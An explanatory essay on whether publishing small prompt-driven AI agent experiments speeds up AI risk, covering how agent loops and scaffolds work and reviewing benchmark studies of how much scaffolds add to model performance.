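# Does publishing small prompt-driven AI agent experiments add to AI risk?

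## Small prompt-driven agents and the argument that sharing them is harmless

A prompt-driven agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, passes the model's output to other software to carry out, and feeds the results back to the model, without retraining it. The large AI companies sell elaborate agents, but a working one can fit on a page or two, and people with no connection to those companies write them as a hobby, for study or for a blog post.

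Some of these people hesitate to publish because they worry that better agents bring forward the date when AI systems can do catastrophic harm, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. *Scaffolded LLMs*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argued that anyone with a computer science degree, some imagination and free time might advance such systems. The usual reply is that agents of this kind are already everywhere, so one more example changes nothing. That reply combines several claims, and judging them requires some knowledge of what the hobbyist has built.

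### Model, prompt, tool call, scaffold

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a likely continuation, one fragment of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which its developer sets in a long and expensive training run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, cites a figure of 30.84 million hours of processor time for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Hobbyists pay for access to a trained model over the internet, or download one, and control only the text that goes in.

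That text, called the prompt, may contain instructions, worked examples, documents or the results of earlier steps. An unchanged model will behave quite differently depending on which of these it receives.

A model by itself produces only text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that an ordinary program can recognise and carry out, for example as a web search, a calculation or a command to the operating system. The format can be crude. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, the developers of the research agent mini-SWE-agent, has the model put each command inside a marked block, which the program extracts with one line of pattern matching. As Guo and colleagues put it, "a proposal is not an executed action", and the surrounding program can check the command, refuse it or run it in a sealed-off copy of the machine.

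The scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the loop, the tools and any memory. Many writers call it a "harness" or "wrapper". In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) study the source code of eleven coding agents. They reserve "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but concede that the two are near-synonyms in practice. This section uses "scaffold" for both. The LessWrong entry on *language model cognitive architecture* lists "language model agents" and "scaffold agents" as other names for the systems themselves, and gives the open-source program AutoGPT as the best-known example.

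Scaffolds vary widely in size. *Scaffolded LLMs* counts even a program that appends "Let's think step by step" to every question as a scaffold, though such a program is not an agent because it takes no actions. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold is about 100 lines long and has one tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace.

### One turn of the loop

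Stripped of detail, the program at the centre of such an agent looks like this:

```
history = [instructions, goal]
repeat, up to a fixed number of steps:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is "exit": stop
    result  = run(command)
    history = history + [reply, result]
```

Suppose the goal is to repair a small program that misreads dates. The script sends the instructions and the goal to the model. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and a command, perhaps one that runs the program's tests. The script finds the command, runs it, and collects the output, in this case an error message pointing to line 41. It adds the reply and the error message to the history and sends it all back to the model. The history now includes the error, so a likely continuation is a command that opens the file at line 41. A few turns later the model returns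 a command that edits the file, then one that reruns the tests, then "exit".

In this design, the model retains nothing between calls. Its only memory is the growing history, which the script resends in full each time. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), which ran mini-SWE-agent on repair tasks, represents turn *i* as a triple (*T*, *A*, *O*) of reasoning, commands and resulting outputs. The model supplies *T* and *A*, and the computer returns *O*. A single prompt cannot provide *O*, because the person who typed the goal did not know about the error on line 41.

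Errors also reach the model through the history. If a command hangs, the agent in the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues stops it after thirty seconds and adds the error message to the history, where the model may respond to it on the next turn. This takes a handful of extra lines of code. A cap on steps or spending ends runs that make no progress; the bug-report study capped runs at 75 steps.

### Where the loop came from

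The usual reference for this design is *ReAct* (October 2022). Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B one to six worked examples of alternating thoughts, actions and observations, all written by a person, and did not change the model's weights. To answer factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

Formally, the agent chooses from the union *A* ∪ *L*, where *A* is the set of actions the environment accepts and *L* is the set of everything one can write in language. An element of *L*, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world, but it enters the context and so influences every later choice.

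The results were uneven. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, the full loop answered 27.4% correctly. That was better than actions without thoughts (25.7%), but worse than reasoning without actions (29.4%) or simply asking the question (28.7%). The best score, 35.1%, came from running the loop and, when it failed to produce an answer in time, taking a majority vote among 21 separate attempts at reasoning. With only one or two examples, the loop beat systems that had learned from thousands of task instances or more, by 34 percentage points in the text game ALFWorld and 10 in the simulated shop WebShop.

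Researchers dispute why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the gains in tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, not from interleaving thought and action. Researchers still use the loop without those examples. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) uses a ReAct loop with a two-sentence system prompt and one tool as its minimal baseline, and *You don't need long context* (2026) builds on a loop that issues one command at a time and appends the result. *ProgramBench* (2026) chose mini-SWE-agent because an agent without specially made tools or prompts gives no model an unfair advantage. "A plain loop" refers to this sort of agent, which researchers use as the ordinary starting point for measuring anything more elaborate.

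### An invented example

A hobbyist might write a sixty-line script around a publicly available model. The script would work through the command line, as in the pseudocode, with two additions. Before the first command, it would prompt the model for a plan and add that to the history. When the model proposed to exit, the script would prompt it to list the faults in its own work, and the loop would continue if it listed any. On a public benchmark of programming tasks, this script might score four percentage points above a plain loop with the same model, which would mean twenty more tasks solved on a benchmark of 500.

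The hobbyist and the script are fictional, but the proportions are realistic. The first agent in the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues is also about sixty lines long, and they say that readers who follow the guide can reach up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) makes a small change to an existing agent. Most of its prompt comes from mini-SWE-agent, and the main addition is text inviting the model to write its own Python tools as it works.

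The four points are a capability gain, meaning an improvement over a stated baseline in what a system can do or what it costs to do it. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared several scaffolds with a standard one called HAL, and warned that many would have looked far more impressive against a baseline with no tool calls. The hobbyist could likewise make the script look better by comparing it with a model that has no access to a command line. Compared with the best public agent, the script might show no gain. Planning and self-criticism also require extra calls to the model, so part of the four-point gain may come from spending more on those calls.

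"Publishing the experiment" could mean releasing the idea, the code and prompts, the score, or the transcripts. The idea fits in a sentence: make the model plan first and criticise itself last. The code and exact prompts would save another programmer perhaps an afternoon of work. The score is evidence that the idea works, and can convince many people who had already considered it that it is worth trying. The transcripts record every turn, so a patient reader can learn from them where the model goes wrong and what helps it recover.

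Publishing some parts of an agent experiment reveals others. Code reveals the idea, and transcripts reveal the idea and often much of the prompts, while the score alone reveals little beyond the fact that something worked. Yao and colleagues released the idea, prompts, code, scores and sample runs. In 2023 ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but withheld the transcripts, the details of its agents and any detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who reports this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, thought the group should eventually share considerably more.

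### The argument in four premises

Spelled out for the hobbyist's script, the usual reply runs as follows.

1. Those who could use the idea already have it.
2. This version of it adds little ability.
3. Whatever it does add would soon appear anyway.
4. So small a speed-up does negligible harm.

Therefore publishing the script is harmless.

Premise 1 is about what people know. Its defenders can cite teaching material such as *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python*, from O'Reilly, an established technical publisher. Premise 2 is about the size of the capability gain. People tend to be modest here about what they can add. For example, a hobbyist who asked LessWrong for advice about a different project doubted, in *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*, that a "complete hobbyist" could add much. Premise 3 is about counterfactual impact, which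 is the difference publishing the script makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. Christiano holds a version of this premise for agents in general, as he is sceptical that such innovations depend on any one person's contribution. Premise 4 is about how harmful any resulting acceleration would be, where acceleration means AI systems reaching a given level of ability sooner.

The premises behave roughly like factors in a product:

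harm ≈ (share of likely users who lack the idea) × (ability it adds) × (time until it would have appeared anyway) × (harm done by each unit of acceleration)

If any factor is close to zero, the added risk is small, whatever the other factors are. The argument is therefore more robust than one in which every premise must hold, because a person who doubts premise 1 can still reach the conclusion through premise 3. But the claim that the risk is "negligible" may also depend on a single factor without anyone having noticed which one.

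Each premise could be false even if the other three are true. Planning and self-criticism may be familiar to everyone who builds agents but new to someone who wants to automate break-ins, and premise 1 would then be false for the people who matter most. An agent that gains only four points on one benchmark could gain much more on other tasks or with next year's model. Rediscovery might be certain but slow if nobody else finds the experiment interesting enough to run. Premise 4 may also be false, because a delay of a few hours may be trivial when one person causes it but not when ten thousand people publish for the same reason.

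How well the argument fits also depends on what the hobbyist releases. Premise 1 covers the idea but not the score or the transcripts, because nobody has those until the hobbyist runs the experiment. For the score and transcripts, the argument has to rely on the remaining premises.

The argument leaves out benefits. A publication that does some harm may still be worth making if it teaches people something they need to know. Christiano defends openness mainly on that ground. He accepts that sharing information about what models can do may speed up progress, but his "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration. He was writing about evaluations by a specialist group, and whether a sixty-line script teaches anyone as much is a separate question. Still, someone who accepts his reasoning could reject all four premises and publish anyway.

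## When an idea counts as already widespread

Premise 1 of the usual reply is that the people who could use the idea already have it. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as having an idea. Plenty of people have heard that an agent does better if it plans first, but many of them could not write an agent that plans.

It helps to separate four kinds of knowledge about a technique. For the hobbyist's sixty-line script they are:

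| Kind of knowledge | What it consists of | In the hobbyist's script |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | What to try | Make the model plan first and criticise itself last |
| Working recipe | Code and prompts that do it | Sixty lines, with prompts that the model follows |
| Tuned version | The wording and limits that do it well for one model and task | The prompts the hobbyist kept after discarding worse ones |
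| Proof | Evidence that it beats a stated baseline | Four points more than a plain loop |

People often acquire these four kinds of knowledge in the order of the table, though someone who sees the score of a commercial agent with secret prompts has proof without a recipe. Each kind may also have reached only some of four groups: researchers at the large laboratories, developers of agent products, hobbyists, and people who want to do harm. Premise 1 therefore has sixteen versions, one for each combination of knowledge and group, and evidence for one version only weakly supports most of the others.

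### Step-by-step prompting, 2020 to 2022

The best-documented case is prompting a language model to write out its steps, an idea older than the agents. A model often gets a multiplication problem wrong when it has to answer immediately, and does better when the prompt leads it to work through the steps. The writer Gwern offers a simple explanation in *NN Inner Monologue*. If each step succeeds with probability *P*, a problem of *n* steps comes out right with probability *Pⁿ*. For five steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the final success rate from about 60% to 95%.

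Gwern dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020. Early users of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text game that ran on it, found that the model failed at simple arithmetic but could manage it inside a fictional dialogue where a character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely. The research group EleutherAI later rediscovered it, as did several academic groups, who called it "scratchpad" or "chain-of-thought" prompting.

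Christiano's account in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* fits these dates. He writes that the technique appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. He thinks it didn't spread further because few people had access to GPT-3 and because the technique did not yet work very well.

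The LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, from GPT-3's early days, describes one such experiment. Its author wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, with one copy of the model returning the first number and another keeping a running total. The author called the idea "un-original" but knew of no earlier implementation, and expected that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce it. A reader who pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon got a muddled reply that recommended calling a function named `recursive_sum()`. The author explained that the user had to keep replying to the model with more information, and that an exact repeat would require copying the saved sessions. The author also admitted that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and had nearly given up several times. The author already knew the principle, but the prompts that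 made it work were new and hard to pass on even to an interested reader.

Convincing scores came later, in 2022, when researchers at Google reported that the company's PaLM model solved about 57% of a set of school maths problems with chain-of-thought prompting and 18% without it. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts nineteen months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper. He treats this as a late discovery that a publicly released model was much more capable than people had thought. It was still unclear how best to write such prompts. According to MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, which cites work from 2022, designing them "feels more like art than science", with a handful of examples that worked for particular tasks and no systematic account of what mattered in them.

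In August 2020, an enthusiast could have correctly concluded that several people had found the trick and that a leading laboratory knew of it. Concluding that everyone who could use it already had it would have been a mistake, even well over a year later. Repeated discovery shows that an idea is easy to find, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who could use it have found it.

How far this applies in 2026 is debatable, because both of Christiano's obstacles have shrunk. Capable models are easy to get, and plain loops work well with them. A trick that visibly works for anyone who tries it should spread faster than one that worked occasionally for a few people with access.

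### Discovery and copying

Christiano's other example is closer to the hobbyist's script. He says that tools such as AutoGPT and LangChain, a library for connecting model calls to one another and to other software, seem to have caught on before they worked in practice, and that people developed and explored them several times independently. He gives no dates or names for these efforts, so this claim is harder to check than the step-by-step prompting example. When he wrote in 2023, the ReAct paper had been public for most of a year, so anyone building a similar loop could have read it.

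Dai (2026), in *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, tries to separate these possibilities by examining the source code and change histories of three open agent programs whose makers began from opposed philosophies: LangChain's Deep Agents, the minimalist Pi, and a system from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The three had arrived at similar designs, but Dai declined to call this independent invention because two teams with the same design "could have read each other". Dai instead sorted the similarities by how they arose. Some looked like parallel discovery. For example, Pi and Deep Agents both adopted a session log that the program only adds to, Pi because of crashes and Deep Agents because of the resources needed to save its state. Other conventions spread by imitation, and DeepSeek's system incorporated a published component of Pi.

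For premise 1, it hardly matters whether a developer copied the loop or invented it, because the developer has it either way. Independent discovery does add some evidence that an idea is widespread, because if several people who left records found it separately, others who left none probably did too. But it matters mainly for premise 3.

### The loop in 2026

There is very strong evidence that both the principle of the plain loop and a working recipe for it are public. Guo and colleagues include the loop in their definition of an agent as a system that perceives, acts and adjusts to feedback, and they list thirteen earlier surveys of the field, the oldest from August 2023. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined thirteen open-source coding agents and found that seven use a sequential ReAct loop as their main structure. Eleven combine several of five basic patterns: ReAct, planning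 before executing, generating a fix and testing it, retrying from scratch, and searching a tree of alternatives. The loop is also a standard component in Dai's three systems. Pi's is a file of 796 lines, DeepSeek's has 515 lines, and Deep Agents takes its loop from another library.

There are also many public projects. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) covers 70, from small teaching examples to industrial systems, and *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a classification of more than 170. These projects change quickly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) followed five open coding agents that appeared between April and November 2025. By February 2026 these had more than 1,600 contributors and over 280,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their developers published between 1.5 and 18 releases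 a week, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two established programming tools over the same period. One of the five, OpenCode, had 716 releases in 278 days.

These studies mostly sample well-known projects, and a project's stars don't prove that anyone has read its code. The studies show that the material is easy to get, but premise 1 is a stronger claim.

Frequent releases are also poor evidence that developers know what works, since a team can publish hundreds of tuned versions without proof that the tuning helped. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code on 50 software repair tasks, twice each, with the same model throughout. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as much text and made nearly twice as many tool calls. The experiment covered only one agent and one model, and between one release and the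 next it could easily miss a gain the size of the hobbyist's, which would be two tasks out of 50.

### Who has which kind of knowledge

Researchers at AI laboratories are probably the most familiar with these ideas already. OpenAI's staff were discussing step-by-step reasoning before any model could do it well, and Guo and colleagues describe a shift towards training planning, tool use and self-checking directly into models. A hobbyist's prompt that asks for a plan is unlikely to introduce these researchers to planning.

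Product developers watch one another closely. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight agents twice, about three months apart, and found what they call convergence turning into imitation. For instance, OpenAI's Codex had copied the names of Claude Code's "hooks", the points where users can attach their own code, and added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions. Even tuned versions that a company keeps private can become public. Rombaut left Claude Code out of his study because Anthropic had not published its source code, but Barbaste and colleagues analysed it from a snapshot that was circulating.

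Tutorials already teach hobbyists the basic agent loop, and the paper by Barbaste and colleagues ends with a ninety-line agent for readers to copy. They note that mini-SWE-agent's reported results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though developers tested their own systems, with different models and at different dates. Hobbyists therefore already have nearly everything they need to build a working agent.

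That isn't true of the design choices around the loop. Rombaut found seven different strategies for context compaction, which shortens the history once it grows too long for the model to handle, and similar disagreement over how to store an agent's state and how to divide work between several models. It is common knowledge in the field that a long history needs shortening, but there is no settled way to do it. An experiment that found a much better way would provide a method that even professionals lack, and its author could not defend publication by pointing out that agents are already widespread.

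The fourth group is the hardest to assess, because studies of coding agents describe what programmers build in public and are little guide to what fraudsters or intruders know. Premise 1 therefore has the least evidence for this group, although it matters most here. Fraudsters and intruders can read tutorials and search for what they don't know, but a search requires some idea of what to look for, and a person who cannot program gets little from a principle until somebody supplies a script that runs. For such a reader, a tidy package with installation instructions could be the first usable version of an idea that every survey mentions.

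### Obvious to whom

Authors usually settle the question by asking whether the idea seems obvious to them. Seth Herd said in a forum discussion that he published his essay on the capabilities and alignment of language model agents because all the ideas in it seemed pretty obvious to him. In the same comment, he estimated that these obvious improvements, a bit of work on memory for past events and on executive function, would lead to artificial general intelligence with perhaps ten times as many model calls as plain prompting. He added that he had thought a little further and was not sure he should publish those thoughts.

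Herd's remark relies only on premise 1. He thought other people already had the ideas, not that the ideas were minor, and he hesitated where he was less confident that others had them. This method is weak because "obvious" describes the author's own state of mind. Episodic memory and executive function are standard terms in psychology, so adding them to an agent may seem natural to someone who knows that field but never occur to someone who learned programming from tutorials. The GPT-3 experiment's author made a related misjudgement in expecting an hour's patience to be enough, since long practice with a set of prompts makes it hard to see how much of the result depends on those prompts.

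Beginners may make the opposite mistake and assume that none of their ideas could be new. The hobbyist who asked LessWrong for advice assumed this, but granted that connecting models of GPT-4's quality to ordinary software had become possible recently enough that even an amateur might find something. A commenter replied that this was possibly too modest. The commenter agreed that inexperienced researchers often start with the same bad ideas, and that a first-year graduate student with a theory of everything is probably wrong. The commenter contrasted this with a narrow technical idea that joins two fields, such as combining language models with directed acyclic graphs (diagrams of linked steps in which the arrows never lead back to an earlier step). Such an idea might be new and even important, but it might also fail, or its author might have overlooked earlier work.

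The history of step-by-step prompting gives the commenter some support. Players of a text game found and discussed the technique before academic researchers named and measured it, although people at OpenAI had thought of it even earlier. The players had the advantage of being among the first to spend hours with a new model. Thousands of people have since looked for such techniques, so an amateur's chances of finding a new kind of loop are presumably worse than they were in 2020. But new models can improve those chances. Gwern points out that nobody predicted the step-by-step effect, that people found it by experimenting after the release, and that it appeared only in large models. An idea that everyone tried and dropped two years ago may work with this year's model, and the person who notices could well be a hobbyist who never heard that it had failed.

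### Checks an author can make

A natural first step is to search for earlier versions of the idea under more than one name. Someone who looked only for "inner monologue" would have missed "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". The planning step in the hobbyist's script appears in Rombaut's list of basic patterns. The principle behind the self-criticism step is also already public. The step resembles Reflexion, a 2023 method that Rombaut describes, in which an agent reflects on failed attempts and stores its reflections for the next try. It also resembles the "verify-on-stop guards" that Barbaste and colleagues catalogue among the recurring designs in commercial and open agents.

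The author can then look for code that a stranger could run, since a description may leave out most of the work. Rombaut stresses that an instruction to interleave thoughts and actions is far from a finished program with memory, tool definitions and error handling. The script is no worse than its predecessors in this respect, because the full code for open agents that plan and retry is available.

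To check whether the idea is as obvious as it seems, the hobbyist could give the one-sentence version to a programmer who has not seen the script and time how long they take to match it. If the programmer gets the four points by evening, the tuned prompts contain little that others lack. If the programmer gets nowhere in a week, the prompts contain knowledge that was not widespread, even if the idea behind them was familiar. A second trial with someone who cannot program would show what the packaged version adds for non-programmers.

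The last check is to search for a published score with a similar model and baseline, and here the script looks less familiar. Dai reports that the developers of Deep Agents removed the planning component from their default setup and kept it as an option for a single model. A developer who followed that change might reasonably believe that most current models no longer benefit from an explicit plan. That developer already knows the principle and could write the code, but a published gain of four points would be news. However, the script adds planning and self-criticism together, so readers could not tell from the score alone which one was responsible.

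## How much prompts and loops add to what a model can do

According to premise 2, the hobbyist's script adds little to what people can already do with the same model. Researchers have measured the effect of scaffolds in many settings, and their results range from no detectable difference to nearly four times as many tasks solved. Much of this variation comes from differences in the baselines they used.

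### Early estimates

Davidson and colleagues (2023) studied changes to a model after its main training run, including scaffolds. They expressed each improvement as the extra training computation needed to match it. Gundlach and colleagues report that Davidson's team found some techniques matched a 10- to 100-fold increase in training computation, and that a scaffold called Language Agent Tree Search matched about a tenfold increase. That scaffold relies on making several submissions and getting feedback on each, so the gain may not carry over to tasks that allow only one attempt. For this reason METR, the testing group formerly known as ARC Evals, left it out of a comparison of agents in March 2024.

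METR tested how much modest extra work could improve a model's abilities. It gathered 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that require web searches, and first ran GPT-4 in a simple loop with a short prompt and two tools. In this loop, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30%.

METR then kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model to pick the best. Success rose eight points to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points either way, and the difference was not statistically significant. METR had also trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so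 prompts and loops alone may account for only part of the rise.

Two popular open-source agents, a 2023 release of AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's plain loop with the same model. Anyone who measured a new agent against those two could have reported a large gain even if the agent was no better than the plain loop.

### The plain loop as a baseline

For programming tasks, the usual plain loop in 2026 is mini-SWE-agent. It runs each command as a separate process, so only file changes and the text in the history carry over from one command to the next. Its developers recommend it as a baseline on the project page, *mini-swe-agent*, and the SWE-bench team runs every model in it when comparing models. The often-quoted figure of a hundred lines of code covers only the agent itself. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives about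 9,000 lines of Python, which presumably includes the supporting code.

This baseline is now hard to beat. On 1 September 2026, the top three entries in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, all used mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. The tutorial by Lieret and colleagues gave a figure of up to 74% for the same kind of loop, so most of the rise since then came from the models. The leaderboard doesn't show that a more elaborate scaffold would have done worse, but one could have added at most three points to Opus 5's score. The hobbyist's four-point gain therefore implies a weaker model or a harder benchmark.

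### Elaborate scaffolds against simple ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested whether these products outperform the scaffolds it had used before. Its measure was "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, a general scaffold in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the agent carries one out.

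To allow for chance, METR recomputed the comparison many times from random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. Earlier checks with other models had not shown major improvements either.

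A written plan, like the one in the hobbyist's planning step, can evidently keep a model on a poor approach as well as a good one. In one run in METR's transcripts, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step. It then submitted that solution instead of going back to try another approach.

Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks in on them, but METR tested them without one. METR also thought that small changes, such as prompting them not to give up early, might moderately improve both products' performance. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage than against an advantage of a few points.

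*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each scaffold ran with two models on the same 50 command-line tasks, with largely identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48% of the tasks and the other two each solved 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38% and the others each solved 46%. For most pairs of scaffolds, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

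With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands 841,000 and OpenCode 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many as Goose. OpenCode took only slightly more turns than Goose, so Vats and Golev attribute most of the gap to the amount of text in each turn. They add that the scaffolds may count tokens differently, which makes the exact ratio less certain than the ordering. The paper's tables of pass rates and failure types also differ by one or two solved tasks for four of the six combinations. On 50 tasks, that is two to four points, as much as the hobbyist's entire gain.

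Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired a benchmark of demanding software tasks, then tested three publicly downloadable models on it, each in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The last two add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of the 642 tasks that each combination solved.

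| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored so close to the maximum that no scaffold could have helped them much. Inkling had more room to improve, and its score varied by up to 7.5 points depending on the scaffold. But it scored 5.8 points higher with mini-SWE-agent than with Pi, and only 1.7 points lower than with OpenCode, so the extra tools did not reliably help.

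Dan and colleagues also broke down the variation between solved and failed runs by factor. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. Particular pairings of model and scaffold added 0.36%, and the remaining 65.0% was variation from run to run.

Any modest effect on a yes-or-no outcome explains little of the variance, so the scaffold's share of 0.29% is compatible with a gain like the hobbyist's. If one scaffold solved 70% of a set of tasks and another 74%, the difference would account for about 0.2% of the variance (0.02² divided by 0.72 × 0.28). In this experiment, the 0.29% share corresponds to average scores of 92.2% for Pi, 94.3% for mini-SWE-agent and 95.2% for OpenCode.

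### Where the scaffold made a large difference

The biggest gaps in ability come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which usually runs each model in both a scaffold built for the benchmark and a general one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent, and 34% in HAL's general scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points. These differences are too large to be due to chance, even on 50 tasks.

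Zhang and colleagues also tested three models of similar strength on 100 software tasks, using three scaffolds. The first was deliberately bare. The second added a way to shorten the history and retries after a tool failed. The third also had the model check its work at every step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. From the first scaffold to the third, scores rose from 52.5% to 65.5% for GLM-5.1, from 55% to 63.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 52% to 60.5% for Kimi K2.6.

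Gundlach and colleagues used HAL's data to study cost. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general scaffold at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching to the specialised scaffold could cut costs as much as two years of progress would. Once they controlled for cost and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. They call the work a first pass and warn that a specialised scaffold may be fitted too closely to its benchmark.

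The experiment closest to the hobbyist's script is *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), by an independent researcher. He tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require web searches, calculations and reading files. He ran each model with three scaffolds: an ordinary ReAct loop, one that made the model write a plan before acting, and one with three roles in which the model planned, acted and rated its progress. Each model made three attempts at every question with each scaffold.

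On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those attempts are counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points for Opus and between 6 and 20 points for the other four models. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Anthropic models did.

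Planning first did not always help. On the easier questions, Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 22.6% with the plan-first scaffold, 23 points below its best score. Starace had also expected planning to help with questions about attached documents, but the results did not support this. A four-point gain with one model is therefore weak evidence of how planning will affect another.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

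ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model in two scaffolds in September 2026. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own service to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

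| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

The same model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter scaffold with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort.

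OpenAI had explained the likely cause two months earlier, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly in the official scaffold. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

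Some coverage compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, had set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, comparing 99.95% with an official score of 30.16%. The 99.95% figure comes from the scaffold's makers, and the two scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games.

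### Why the results disagree

The large gains mostly come from comparisons with a scaffold that limited the model. HAL's general scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, which seems poorly suited to software repair. The barest scaffold of Zhang and colleagues did nothing to help the model recover when a tool failed, whereas even the tutorial agent feeds error messages back to the model. Their second scaffold is a more reasonable baseline, and moving from it to the third added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Those gains are much closer to the hobbyist's four points, and with 100 tasks and two runs each, they are uncertain by several points.

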